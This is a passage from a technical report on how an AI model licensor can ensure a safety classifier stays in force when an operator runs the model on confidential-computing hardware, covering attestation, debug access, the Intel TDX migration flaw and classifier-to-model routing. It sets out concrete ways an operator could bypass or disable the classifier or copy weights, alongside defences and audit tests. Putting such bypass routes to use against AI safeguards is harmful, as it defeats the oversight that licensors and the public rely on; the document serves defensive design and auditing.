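The measured image is the licensor's clearest evidence, provided the licensor knows what the image contains. Hess and colleagues warned that a single Meta engineer could have secretly changed the CVM software and that nobody was likely to find the change. A licensor should therefore build the image itself or be able to rebuild it from source.

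The operator runs the network, so it can influence which machine receives the answers even when the address they are sent to is measured. The server therefore also has to verify what is running at that address, which a later section discusses. If the classifier runs in the same process as the model, the answers do not need to be sent to an address, and this problem does not arise.

A signed file suits the threshold better, because the licensor can tighten the threshold without rebuilding the image. Private Processing is a partial precedent. Meta lists "thresholds for integrity checks" among the items it records in the outside log, separately from the software, but doesn't explain what the checks do. Meta also hides the traffic to classification models so that its staff cannot infer the models' results. In a licensed system with similar privacy, the licensor could not rely on a drop in blocked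 answers to detect a loosened threshold.

Timeout behaviour should not be a setting, for the reasons given in the Azure case. If the measured code always refuses on a timeout, the operator can safely choose the time limit. A shorter limit only causes more refusals, which the operator's customers will notice.

### How a signed file can fail

Three of the less severe findings show what can go wrong with signed or logged files. One was the missing expiry date. In another, Hess and colleagues altered a file on a test machine so that it no longer matched its approved hash. The checking program reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. Meta had intended the service to depend on the check, but the tool that built the CVM image did not apply that dependency. Meta fixed this, and the auditors confirmed that a failed check now prevents startup.

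The last of the three was still unresolved in the final report. Meta hashed the contents of private files such as model weights and prompts, but not their names. In some cases a person could rename files without changing the hash and make the system use approved contents for the wrong purpose. Meta replied that these files contain no code and that its internal reviews limit the risk.

That reply is reasonable for a system designed mainly to stop someone from running malicious code. It would not reassure a licensor, because a safeguard threshold isn't code either. If a licensor had approved a strict settings file for general use and a permissive one for testing, an operator could disable the safeguard by swapping the files' names, without changing their approved contents. The hash should cover the names, and each file should state its purpose and the model version it applies to.

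### Why some settings stay outside the measurement

Putting every setting into the measured image would be simple but would make the system hard to run. Each machine has its own network details and certificates, so each would have a different measurement, and the licensor could no longer compare them all with one approved value. Certificates also expire, and replacing one would change the machine's measurement.

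Another reason Meta's engineers proposed separating the application from the rest of the CVM was to keep measurement from becoming a bottleneck for every new version. Hess and colleagues warned that an application that broke out of its container could make the CVM report false measurements for it. They recommended that the CVM check each package against the log before loading it, and refuse any without a valid proof.

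Operators also need to tune classifiers locally. A hospital's patients may describe injuries in terms that a general threshold would block. If every adjustment needs a new image and a new approval, the operator may press the licensor for a looser setting everywhere.

An allow-list can leave the operator some of this freedom. The measured code lists the settings the operator may change and the range for each, and rejects everything else. For a threshold, the range could allow only stricter values. Meta already does this for patch levels. When the phone and the server have different minimums, the server uses the higher one. A licensed workload could likewise use the stricter of the licensor's threshold and the operator's. The code has to define "stricter" precisely, since Azure's "Low" threshold blocks the most.

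A hospital that needs a looser threshold would have to get a signed exception file from the licensor. The file should name the deployment and include an expiry date and a version number, and the workload should reject any version older than the latest it has accepted. The operator could try to erase the workload's record of that version by restarting it, so the key-release authority should also check the version before releasing the key.

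Re-attestation suits changes that are too important for an allow-list. The workload stops, loads the new settings, and must pass attestation again before it receives the key. Reloading a large model may take a long time, and the operator will need spare machines to avoid an interruption. If the workload can instead apply signed changes while running, it should send the licensor a new report that includes a hash of the changes. The licensor must be able to act on a bad report, for example by letting the workload's permission to run expire.

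For most licences, the refusal rule and the list of permitted settings belong in the measured image, and the threshold belongs in a signed file that expires. The operator can set time limits and stricter local thresholds.

### Testing for unmeasured settings

Trail of Bits believes that negative testing, which checks what happens when a component misbehaves or receives bad input, could have caught many of the issues. Tests that only confirm that a correct system starts correctly would have missed all four main findings.

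An auditor can begin by listing everything the workload receives from the host, including files, environment variables, hardware tables, virtual devices and the time. For each item, the licensor should be able to show that the measurement covers it or that measured code checks it. Any item that is neither measured nor checked needs an explanation of why its worst possible value would do no harm.

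Next, the auditor should change each safeguard setting on an isolated copy of the workload. If the setting is in the measured image, the key-release authority should withhold the key. If it is in a signed file, the workload should not start. The auditor should repeat the changes after startup, when they should have no effect, and also try a settings file that has expired or that the licensor has replaced. The auditor should also test the verifier with a reused attestation report and with one whose patch level does not match its certificate.

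Finally, the auditor can test the running service with harmless phrases that the licensor has trained the classifier to score just above the approved threshold. If the service lets through the model's answer to one of them, the threshold is wrong, wherever the setting is stored. An operator that recognised the phrases could block just those, so the licensor should keep them secret and change them often.

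## Debug and maintenance access: the Intel TDX migration flaw

An operator with a debugger or an administrator's shell inside a CVM can copy the decrypted weights or stop the classifier without tampering with the CVM's settings. Copying the weights breaks the fifth condition for a required safeguard, and stopping the classifier breaks the first. Vendors provide this access so engineers can diagnose faults, and they also give licensors ways to detect and refuse it. In 2025, engineers at Google found a flaw in Intel's TDX that bypassed one of the most important of these checks. After a CVM had passed attestation with debugging off and received its secrets, a malicious host could turn debugging on during a migration and expose the CVM's contents.

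### Ordinary access and what attestation shows

Confidential containers run each Kubernetes workload in its own CVM. Administrators are untrusted, and so are the commands they normally use to read a container's logs or open a shell in it. Red Hat (2025) describes how this makes it harder to fix faults that appear only in production.

| Access | Why it exists | What the operator gains | What the licensor should require |
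|---|---|---|---|
| CVM debug attribute | Examining a virtual machine from the host | The CVM's private memory and processor state | A report that shows the attribute off |
| GPU developer mode | Profiling and tracing code | A GPU with its protections disabled | A GPU report that shows full confidential mode |
| Debug guest image | Testing on data that is not sensitive | Remote login with full privileges | A report that shows a production image |
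| Remote shell | Repairing a running container | Commands inside the workload | A measured runtime policy that forbids shells, because the report will not show one opened later |
| Memory dump | Diagnosing a crash | Ciphertext if the host makes the dump with debugging off, but readable data if software inside the CVM makes it | An approved image that cannot export dumps |
| Break-glass access | Restoring service in an emergency | Whatever the emergency procedure allows | A new approval whenever a measured part changes |

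The entries for shells and memory dumps are partly inferences from how measurement works.

The CVM's debug attribute gives the operator the most access. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel considers any CVM with this attribute enabled untrusted. The attribute is one bit in a field that every TDX attestation report includes, so the key-release policy needs only one rule to refuse debuggable machines.

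### The GPU's developer mode

NVIDIA's GPUs can run with confidential computing off, on, or in developer mode. When it is on, NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters, which an attacker could use as a side channel. Firewalls also block the developer tools that engineers need to find out why a program is slow, according to an operations guide from NVIDIA (2025). Developer mode gives engineers access to those tools. It follows the same workflow as full protection but with the security disabled, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*. A program that runs in one mode will therefore usually run in the other.

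With full protection on, the GPU driver accepts no work until someone sets a "ready" bit, normally after attestation. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) lists a known issue where the bit is already set in developer mode. A workload that checked only the bit could load the weights onto an unprotected GPU. NVIDIA advises users to attest the GPU before giving it any work, because attestation detects developer mode and fails.

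A user can set the bit by hand even in full confidential mode. The bit helps a cooperative administrator avoid mistakes, but a licensor can't treat it as evidence, so the licensor's key-release authority has to check the signed GPU report.

### Debug images in Google's Confidential Space

Confidential Space is a Google Cloud service for processing data that the workload's operator is not allowed to see. Google supplies a minimal operating system, and the workload runs on it in a container. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* describes two versions of the operating system. The production version shuts the operator out, while the debug version lets the operator log in with full privileges and keeps the machine running after the workload finishes. Google Cloud recommends the debug version until developers are confident in their code, and the production version once they start using sensitive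 data.

The same container can run on either version. If a licensor put the model and its classifier in an approved container and checked only the container's hash, the operator could start the container on the debug version and still receive the key. The model and classifier would be genuine, but the operator would fully control the machine running them.

NCC Group, which also audited Meta's Private Processing, considered a similar mistake in its review of Confidential Space. In *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) found no major vulnerabilities in the service's design or its use of Intel TDX. But they warned that a workload's author might write an access policy that admitted debug images, through inexperience or under an attacker's influence. An operator could then steal the token that proves a successful attestation and use it to reach the protected data.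 The auditors listed "no existing control" for this threat.

The auditors' remedy was to require the label "STABLE", which Google gives to supported production images and never to debug images. Google had already documented the label, but the auditors thought some readers would not realise how important it was. A licensor's key-release policy needs the same rule.

The label also helps to exclude old software, though not yet reliably. Google supports a stable image for about six months, but it won't start removing the label at the end of that period until April 1, 2027. A stricter label, "LATEST", lasts about a month. Google advises against requiring it for long-running workloads, because a new release could make a running workload fail its next attestation. Until April 2027, a licensor that wants to exclude old images without risking such failures should also set a minimum version.

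### Break-glass access

Break-glass access is emergency access that bypasses normal controls, usually to restore a failed service. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the operator restart, delete, move or replace a workload in an emergency, but does not give the operator unencrypted keys or an interactive session that crosses the licensor's boundary. If the emergency work changes a measured component, the key-release authority stops releasing production keys until someone reviews, approves and registers the new measurement.

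Withholding keys takes effect only the next time a CVM starts. A running CVM still holds the weights it has already decrypted, so the ban on interactive sessions has to protect those.

Approval is another weak point. During an outage, the operator will want a replacement image approved quickly, and leaving out the classifier may look like a reasonable way to simplify the repair. If the licensor approves that image, it will pass attestation for as long as the approval lasts. Licensors should approve a recovery image in advance, with the classifier included, and give any emergency approval a short expiry date.

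Operators also need enough information to repair the service without looking inside it. NVIDIA's version of the page for virtual machines allows measurements such as response times, GPU use and application errors, but not prompts, answers, weights or keys. The licensor decides which events the workload reports, and the operator decides whether to collect them. NVIDIA's list does not mention classifiers, but the counts of checked and unchecked requests suggested in the Azure case would fit the same rules. The licensor would have to add these counts to the workload and require in the licence that the operator keep them.

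### How live migration works

All of these checks assume that a CVM that starts with debugging off will keep it off. Live migration gave a malicious host a way to turn debugging on.

Cloud companies use live migration to move running virtual machines between servers, so that they can replace hardware or update firmware with only a brief pause for customers. For an ordinary virtual machine, the host software reads the memory and copies it. The host must not be able to read the memory of a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which makes migration much more complicated.

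In Intel's design, a small helper CVM on each server checks the other server's attestation against a migration policy, and the two helpers exchange encryption keys. The TDX Module, Intel's software for managing CVMs, then encrypts the migrating CVM's memory and state on the old server. The host transfers the encrypted data to the new server, where another copy of the module decrypts it. Software inside the migrating CVM takes no part in the move and isn't notified of it.

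Version 1.5 of the module added live migration and support for running nested virtual machines inside a CVM. According to Swidowski and colleagues, the module grew by 34,862 lines of code from version 1.0. A licensor has to trust all of that added code, even if its own workload doesn't use the new features.

Google and Intel reviewed version 1.5 of TDX over five months in 2025. Google's engineers read the code, wrote their own testing tools and used Gemini models to help with the analysis. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, Intel's account of the project (Valamehr, 2026), reports five vulnerabilities and another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

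### From migratable to debuggable

The most serious vulnerability, CVE-2025-30513, was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw affecting CVMs that the host was allowed to migrate. Intel does not permit a migratable machine to be debuggable, and the module enforced this by checking the machine's attributes as it imported them on the destination server. But the import could pause partway through, and during a pause a malicious host could change the attributes by another route. The module did not check them again at the end of the import.

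With debugging on, the host could read the CVM's private memory and state. Swidowski and colleagues built a working demonstration in which the host obtained the key that decrypts the migrated data. They used one server as both source and destination, so an operator would not have needed a second one. The original machine could also have kept running, so customers might not have noticed anything.

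In the scenario Google's engineers describe, the CVM was set up correctly, passed attestation and received confidential data before the attack began. Debugging was off when the verifier checked, so a policy of refusing debuggable machines would not have helped. Asking the original machine for a new report probably would not have helped either, because the attack changed the attributes of the imported copy.

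The demonstration did not involve an AI model, but it applies fairly directly to licensed weights. After key release, a host that could read the CVM's memory could search it for the decryption key or the decrypted weights, then run the model elsewhere without its classifier.

The flaw also threatened the CVM's integrity, because the host could complete a migration with the CVM in a different state from the original. In principle, a host could use this to alter a classifier without changing the model. Google's engineers did not demonstrate such an attack, and an operator that wanted to escape the licence altogether would find it more useful to copy the weights.

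The other four vulnerabilities could let a malicious host or CVM read confidential memory belonging to the TDX Module itself.

### The fix and the delay before disclosure

Intel's fix marks an import as in progress from the start and blocks the other route for setting attributes until the import finishes. Intel (2026) rates the flaw as high severity, at 8.4 out of 10 on the current scale. An attacker would have needed privileged access to the host, which an operator already has but an outsider would find hard to get.

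According to Swidowski and colleagues, the first version with all five fixes is 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14, depending on the processor. Intel's advisory lists versions up to 1.5.20 and 2.0.12 as affected. Neither source clearly classifies the few versions in between, so a licensor should reject them and require the versions named as fixed.

Intel distributed the fixes between September and December 2025 and disclosed the flaws on February 10, 2026. Cloud companies needed several months to test and install the update, and customers needed time to change their attestation policies. Intel planned to wait until after disclosure to begin the process that lets customers verify the update through attestation. Before disclosure, operators could have had the fix, and perhaps some knowledge of the flaw, while licensors had no public reason to demand a newer version.

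Google found that none of its customers had been exposed to CVE-2025-30513, because it had never enabled live migration for CVMs in production. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the other four vulnerabilities against its customers. These findings do not cover other clouds or machines on an operator's own premises.

### Refusing migratable machines

A licensor could have blocked this attack before anyone knew about it by refusing to release keys to migratable CVMs. The attestation report shows whether a CVM is migratable, and CVE-2025-30513 affected only those that were. Google's engineers told customers to check that migration was off until the fix was fully deployed.

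Such a policy would not have protected against some of the other vulnerabilities in the new code. Even if the licensor's CVM was not migratable, a malicious host could attack the module through a different CVM on the same server. Swidowski and colleagues recommend switches that turn off migration or debuggable CVMs for a whole server, with the settings visible in attestation. A licensor could then require that the relevant feature be turned off for the whole server.

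Operators would lose a convenient way to maintain their machines. Without live migration, they would have to stop the workload, start it on another server, pass attestation again and reload the weights. Suppose this takes 15 minutes. An operator with ten copies of the model could move them one at a time and lose 10% of its capacity for two and a half hours. An operator with a single copy would have a 15-minute outage. Monthly outages of this length would total three hours a year, about a third of the downtime that 99.9% availability allows.

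The operator of a large model would probably lose less from a ban on migration. Intel's migration process moves the CVM's memory, but a running model's weights are mostly in the GPU. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, a confidential GPU must be reset and wiped before it will set up a new secure session. An operator who moved the CVM to a server with a different GPU would therefore probably have to reload the model anyway. A classifier that runs in its own CVM without a GPU would be easier to migrate, so its operator would lose more from a ban.

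A better objection is that refusing migration may delay security updates. Operators use migration to install updates without interrupting service, and without it they may put updates off, leaving known flaws open for longer. A licensor that refuses migration should therefore also set a minimum TDX Module version and a deadline for meeting it after a serious flaw becomes public.

The licensor should also check what a platform's "up to date" label means. Google's label, for example, shows that the TDX version matched Intel's reference values when Google began installing it. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* warns that this does not guarantee that Google's machines match Intel's latest values.

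Now that Intel has fixed the flaw, a licensor could allow migration again, but it would have more to inspect. Intel's design does not impose rules on the migration policy or authenticate the helper CVM's software. Both appear in the attestation report, and Swidowski and colleagues say customers must review them. A careless policy could let a CVM move from a patched server to a vulnerable one, and the software inside would get no notice of the change. The review did not examine Intel's helper software, which the team did not consider ready.

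For licensed weights on GPUs, refusing migration is the better default because operators lose little without it. A licensor that does allow migration should set the same minimum version for both servers and should itself approve the migration policy. It should also limit how long the workload can run before attesting again, so that the licensor eventually learns of a change of server.

### NVIDIA's acceptance tests

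Google's customers can confirm from an attestation report that migration is off, but many other protections need a practical test. NVIDIA publishes nine acceptance tests for each version of its reference architecture. The table condenses the Kubernetes tests in *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*. The appendix of the same name for virtual machines follows nearly the same plan.

| What the tester does | Required result | Evidence to keep |
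|---|---|---|
| Starts an approved workload with a harmless test key | The key service releases the key only after attestation succeeds | The verifier's decision, the key-release log and the state of the service |
| Changes the image, runtime policy or launch settings | The workload gets no key | A denial that identifies the difference |
| Takes the GPU out of confidential mode | Launch, attestation or key release fails closed | The GPU's state or the reason attestation failed |
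| Uses expired or missing attestation certificates and related data | Attestation fails before key release | The verifier's error and the item at fault |
| Makes the key service unavailable or has it refuse | The workload fails closed | The error, key and request identifiers, and policy version |
| Has the licensor disable a key | The workload cannot decrypt the model at startup | The denial, key identifier and policy version |
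| Replaces a key or model | The new one works and the old key is unavailable | The new measurements and an audit record |
| Tries to gain administrative access | Access fails, or follows the break-glass procedure without exposing the model or keys | A denial naming the rule that blocked access, and a record with no model data |

The tester tries different administrative paths on each version. On Kubernetes, these are remote commands in the container, debugging tools, a privileged container, access from the underlying server and a memory dump. On a virtual machine, they are remote login, debugging tools, the console, access from the host and a memory dump made by the host's virtualization software.

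The last row allows a break-glass exception that a licensor should not accept as written. An administrator could enter a container and stop the classifier without seeing the weights or keys, and the test would still pass because nothing confidential had leaked. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* sets a stricter rule for Kubernetes. It prohibits remote login, remote commands and administrator shells, and requires an attempted remote command to fail. A licence should apply that rule to any container that holds the model or the classifier.

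The test for a disabled key checks only that the workload cannot start after the licensor disables its key. A workload that is already running has decrypted the weights and may not need the key again. A licensor that wants to be able to stop a running service should also test disabling the key while the service runs, and measure how long the model continues to answer.

Neither appendix includes a test for live migration. A tester could add one by starting the workload on a migratable CVM and checking that the key service refuses it.

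### A test for a missing classifier

The published tables contain no test for a missing or bypassed safety classifier, so a deployment could pass all nine tests without a classifier. This omission is consistent with the architecture's scope. NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* does not mention the gap and refers readers only to restrictions on container software and Kubernetes servers.

A licensor could add the tests below in the same format. They need an isolated copy of the service and a harmless test phrase like those in the WhatsApp case.

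| What the tester does | Required result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Submits an otherwise approved workload with the classifier removed | The workload gets no key | A denial that identifies the changed measurement |
| Stops the classifier while the model is running | The model releases no answers until the classifier is working again | The time of the stop, the time of the last released answer and the number of refused requests |
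| Sends the test phrase through every available route to the model | The classifier blocks the phrase, or the route is closed | A list of the routes and the result for each |
| Restarts and then replaces the workload under the break-glass procedure | The first answer after each change has a classifier verdict | The emergency approval, the new attestation and the first verdict |

For the second test, the licensor will probably have to supply a test build, because a correctly locked production system should give the tester no way to stop the classifier. The test build should differ from the production version only in letting the tester stop the classifier, and it should have its own measurement and a key that decrypts a harmless test model. Otherwise an operator could misuse it as another debug image.

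The third test depends on a complete list of routes. The tester should start with the routes in the approved network configuration and then scan the running service for others, since an operator's list could omit an important one.

NVIDIA's template assigns validation to the hardware supplier or integrator and to solution architects. They are well placed to test the GPU and the key service, but they may have no incentive to check whether the licensor's classifier can be bypassed, and the operator may be their customer. The licensor, or an auditor it appoints, should run the classifier tests before releasing the production key.

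## A safety classifier attested separately from the model it guards

A licensor may want to run the classifier and the model on separate machines because a classifier is usually much smaller than the model, may need more frequent updates, and can serve several copies of the model at once. Both machines can pass attestation with the right code and settings and with debugging off. But the operator's network carries the text between them, and neither attestation report covers what happens on that network. This threatens the third condition for a required safeguard, that every request passes through it.

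### The boundary in Anthropic's design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out principles for running a model on hardware that the model's owner does not control. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.

The reference design has one TEE on one host machine. A program inside the TEE decrypts the weights, loads the model and produces the answers. The operator runs everything else on the host, including the program that starts the TEE and the proxies that carry its traffic. The TEE can reach the outside world only through a tunnel to those programs.

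Key release works much as it does in NVIDIA's architecture. The TEE's attestation document includes a temporary public key, which the key service uses to encrypt its reply. A customer can check the TEE in a similar way before sending a prompt. In a simpler version, the operator decrypts the prompts and forwards them to the TEE, so the operator sees every prompt and chooses what to pass on.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic aim to keep weights and users' data secret with this design. They do not place a safety classifier in it or explain how a separate classifier and model would authenticate each other. They list interception as a risk, because an attacker who controls the host is well placed to read or alter traffic to and from the TEE.

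They recommend making the program in the TEE a generic loader, so that one approved program can run many models. Its measurement would then be the same whichever model it loaded. The key service would still control the licensed weights, but a classifier's weights may be public and unencrypted. An operator could therefore substitute a classifier that approves everything without changing the measurement. To prevent this, the measured code has to check a hash of the classifier's weights.

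They also recommend putting as little software as possible in the TEE, since a bug in any of it could expose the model. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the classifier elsewhere.

### Services that use several TEEs

WhatsApp's Private Processing already separates a checking model from the model it checks. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe an orchestrator, a summarising model and the Output Guard model, each in its own TEE. The user's encrypted connection ends inside the orchestrator, so measured software controls where the messages go.

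Attestation between these TEEs is one-way. The orchestrator checks each model's report before sending that model any data, but the models do not check the orchestrator's. This suits a privacy system, where the sender needs to verify the recipient. A licensor also needs the model server to verify the client sending each request. Otherwise, the operator could write its own client and leave out the guard.

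Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models in the cloud with privacy protections meant to match those of on-device processing. Google describes mutual attestation between the device and a frontend server, which then opens encrypted channels to the model servers. Google provisions the model servers only after they pass attestation, and the device relies on the frontend to verify them. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy* reports that Google's technical brief describes two-way attestation between trusted nodes, which is closer to what a licensor needs. However, NCC Group (2025) noted limits in how fully its review covered attestation and encryption between the frontend and the model servers, the link a licensor would most want an auditor to examine.

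The AI developer Cohere offers a hosted service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* puts the network, the load balancer and the scheduling software outside the trust boundary, where they can route traffic but cannot read it. That is enough to protect a customer's privacy, but an operator that controls routing may still be able to send a request around a classifier without reading it.

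### An example with two valid reports

In this illustrative example, which none of these sources tested, a classifier service and a model server each run approved software in their own CVM, and both pass attestation. The operator's unmeasured router passes text between them. It should send each prompt to the classifier, forward approved prompts to the model, and have the classifier check each answer before delivering it.

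| What the router does | What the classifier checks | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the intended route | The prompt and the answer | The customer receives a checked answer |
| Skips the classifier | Nothing | The model answers an unchecked prompt |
| Changes the prompt after the check | A harmless prompt | The model answers a different prompt |
| Changes the answer before the check | A harmless substitute | The customer receives the original, unchecked answer |
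| Reuses an old approval | A prompt from an earlier request | The model answers a new, unchecked prompt |
| Leaves out part of the conversation | Only the latest message | The model also reads earlier, unchecked messages |

The attestation reports are valid in every row. They describe the software on each machine, which has not changed, and contain nothing about individual requests.

The last row could also result from an honest mistake, such as using a classifier that can read less text than the model. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes phones sending the conversation history with every request, because the servers keep none of it. In such a system, the classifier has to check the history, the latest message and any instructions the operator has added.

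Comparing the number of answers with the number of verdicts, as suggested in the Azure case, helps less here. If the router sent only the 1,000 prohibited requests in that example around the classifier, the classifier would still check 99.99% of the day's 10 million requests. The router could hide the 1,000 missing verdicts from the licensor by sending 1,000 harmless prompts through the classifier twice. The totals would then match, so the licensor has to match verdicts to individual texts.

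### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, by Xisen Jin and colleagues, describes a system that ties evidence that a guardrail ran to individual responses. It is for people who use an AI agent that someone else runs and cannot tell whether its advertised guardrail is on.

A wrapper program contains the guardrail's code and settings, and all of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through it. The measurement covers the wrapper and the small operating system beneath it, but not the agent, which the developer loads later and wants to keep private.

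A proof is an attestation document containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the prompt and response, signed with a key that the TEE platform protects. The user compares the measurement with the published code and recomputes the hash. In simulated attacks, these checks detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the attestation document and all 100 changes to the response.

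Jin and colleagues left the prompt out of the hash in their chatbot demonstration, so a licensor could not use the proof to determine which prompt had produced a response. A user could still use it to confirm that the response had come through the guardrail.

The system added 34% to response times on average. In one of the two tests, safety checks slowed from 421 to 547 milliseconds, and response generation slowed from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Producing each attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one, mainly because the whole protected environment had to fit in memory.

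These overheads are a poor guide to the overhead of guarding a licensed model, because the wrapper called both the agent's language model and the safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, through outside APIs instead of running them inside the TEE. A proof therefore showed that approved code had called a classifier service, but not which weights the service had used. The wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but the user still has to decide whether to trust it.

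The guardrails also made many mistakes. On a dataset of toxic and ordinary conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples and flagged 11% of the safe ones. Of the examples it flagged, 59% were unsafe. A separate fact-checking guardrail caught 81% of false statements, and 71% of its flags were correct. Real traffic would give different figures, but at Llama Guard's rates, a classifier in the earlier example would miss 460 of the 1,000 prohibited requests, which would receive answers with valid proofs, and would flag about 1.1 million harmless requests a day.

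Jin and colleagues warn against presenting a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety, because the guardrail's code is public and a malicious developer can practise getting past it. They also warn that the unmeasured agent must not be able to bypass the measured wrapper, because an agent that could run arbitrary commands inside the TEE might do so without changing the measurement. They suggest limiting the late-loaded part to prompts and other material that cannot run as code. A licensor should apply the same rule to any plug-ins or tools an operator wants to add beside a classifier.

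A cautious user can reject a response that has no proof. As in the Azure case, an operator that wants a prohibited answer would accept it without proof, so measured software has to check the proof before it releases the answer.

### KNOX

In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) describe a monitor that must approve an agent's action before it happens. They built it as a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where regulators can watch an AI system before it goes on the market.

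A planning model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the task should need, such as reading a file and then sending an email. Another model carries out the task, and a monitor compares each proposed call with the plan and blocks any that differ. The monitor and the software that controls the agent run in one Intel confidential virtual machine, and the models run on an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, so no untrusted router controls which actions reach the monitor.

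The monitor made no errors when it could compare a proposed call exactly with the plan. Deciding whether an action complied with privacy law was harder and needed another language model as a judge. The judge blocked every prohibited disclosure with two of the three models that carried out tasks, and 81.8% with the third. It allowed between 90% and 96% of permitted disclosures. A safety classifier makes judgments of this sort, so a licensor should not expect it to be as accurate as the exact comparisons.

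The monitor also cannot inspect what a tool does while it runs. In a test of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of unauthorised system calls (a program's requests to the operating system), and adding operating-system restrictions raised this to 100%. But the hardware report does not prove that these restrictions were in force, because the software sets them for each prompt after launch. Duddu and colleagues propose adding them to a measurement that the CVM can extend while it runs.

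KNOX records every action and verdict in a chain. For record number i, the chain value is

c(i) = H(c(i−1), i, m(i))

where H is a cryptographic hash function and m(i) is the hash of the record's contents. Removing, reordering or changing a record changes the final value. One hardware attestation covers that value and the structure of the whole record, so a regulator can check an entire run without a separate hardware report for each action.

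The added overhead was below 1% in every test. A hardware attestation took about 4 milliseconds, while a signature made with a key inside the CVM took about 0.1 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time the judge takes to reach a decision and the slowdown from the TEE itself, which the researchers estimated at less than 7% based on earlier benchmarks. The 1% therefore covers checking exact rules and producing evidence, and a licensor would have to add the overhead of running a classifier.

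Duddu and colleagues consider an attacker who makes the agent misbehave by planting instructions in outside content that it reads. They do not trust the host's software, but they exclude attacks that require physical access to the machine. KNOX would therefore protect a licensed model from its operator only if something else prevented physical tampering.

### Three ways to join the classifier and the model

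The simplest remedy is to run the classifier and the model in the single measured workload already described, so the text passing between them stays off the operator's network. The measured code still has to check both sets of weights. This remedy doesn't work if the model needs several machines, because the parts then have to authenticate each other anyway.

When the classifier and the model run on separate machines, the model server can refuse every connection that does not come from an approved classifier. The customer's encrypted connection ends inside the classifier, which checks the prompt, passes it to the model and checks the answer before returning it. The operator's network carries only encrypted text.

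For this to work, the model server has to check the attestation of the machine connecting to it. *PRA-TLS* (2026) develops a way to attest the connecting application. The attestation also has to be tied to the key for that connection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that if the evidence contains only a random number, an attacker between two machines may be able to pass on genuine evidence and read the traffic in both directions. Stronger designs add data specific to the connection to the evidence, such as the server's certificate.

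The server must also check that the approved software has the right role. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that one type of TEE might be confused with another. Meta's transparency proofs now name the type of software they cover, and Meta uses these names in policies on which TEEs may connect to which services. A licensor may have approved a gateway or a logging service as well as the classifier, but a valid report from the gateway or logging service should not open a connection to the model.

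The third remedy is for the classifier to sign each verdict together with hashes of the text it checked. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a similar signature, covering the instructions, inputs, model and output. For a classifier, the signature should cover the decision, everything the model read, the complete answer, the classifier's version and settings, and a random number the model server creates for that request. The model server holds the answer until it receives a matching verdict. A changed prompt, a substituted answer or a reused approval would then fail the check.

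Signed verdicts have some practical drawbacks. Both machines must hash exactly the same text, because even a stray space changes the hash. Anyone who holds the hash of a short prompt can test guesses against it, so the hash should include a secret random value if the records leave the protected machines. If the service streams its answers, the classifier needs to sign each section in order, perhaps with a chain like the one in KNOX.

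The table compares the overhead for an operator with ten copies of a model. It assumes that two copies of a 16-gigabyte classifier could serve all ten, that the licensor updates the classifier weekly, and that restarting a model takes 15 minutes, as in the migration example.

| Remedy | Updating | Scaling | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measured workload | Each model copy stops for 13 hours a year | Ten classifiers need about 160 GB of memory | No network step between classifier and model |
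| Model server accepts only the classifier | The licensor approves each new version, and the model keeps running | Two shared classifiers need about 32 GB | Network delay on each request, plus an attestation for each new connection |
| Signed verdicts | The licensor approves each new version and its signing key, and the model keeps running | Two shared classifiers need about 32 GB, and text can take any route | Network delay on each request, plus about 0.1 milliseconds per signature |

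Those 13 hours alone would put an operator with a single copy over the downtime that 99.9% availability allows. Weekly updates are realistic for at least part of such a system, since Meta releases its base CVM images weekly to include the latest operating-system fixes.

An attestation takes from about 4 milliseconds in KNOX to 98 in Proof-of-Guardrail. If a connection carries 1,000 requests, even a 98-millisecond attestation adds only about 0.1 milliseconds to each. Longer connections save more time, but the model server then takes longer to detect that the licensor has withdrawn a classifier version. Limiting connections to about an hour would be a sensible starting point.

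To sign its verdicts, the classifier should create a signing key inside its TEE and have the hardware certify the key once. At 10 million requests a day, with one signature for the prompt and one for the answer, signing would take about 33 minutes of processor time a day at KNOX's speed. Requesting a hardware attestation for each verdict would take about 22 hours.

If the classifier and model fit on one machine, running them as a single measured workload is the best way to guard against serious harms, because it leaves the licensor with the fewest connections to check. Larger services will probably need shared classifiers. In that case, the model server should accept connections only from the classifier, and the classifier should sign its verdicts to create a record that an auditor can match to individual answers. In both arrangements, the system must return no answer when a verdict is missing,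 or the operator could bypass the safeguard by taking the classifier down.

### Testing the connection

The auditor needs an isolated copy of the service and control of the network between its parts, since the operator would have that control. Tests that use only the normal customer interface will follow the intended route and miss the problem.

The auditor should first try to reach the model server from a machine with no attestation, then from an approved workload that is not the classifier, and finally from a classifier version that the licensor has withdrawn. The server should refuse all three.

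The next tests use harmless text. The auditor changes one word of a prompt after the classifier has approved it, substitutes a different answer before the check, and presents an old verdict with a new request. The service should not release an answer in any of these cases. A long conversation with the licensor's test phrase near the beginning will show whether the classifier processes as much of the conversation as the model does.

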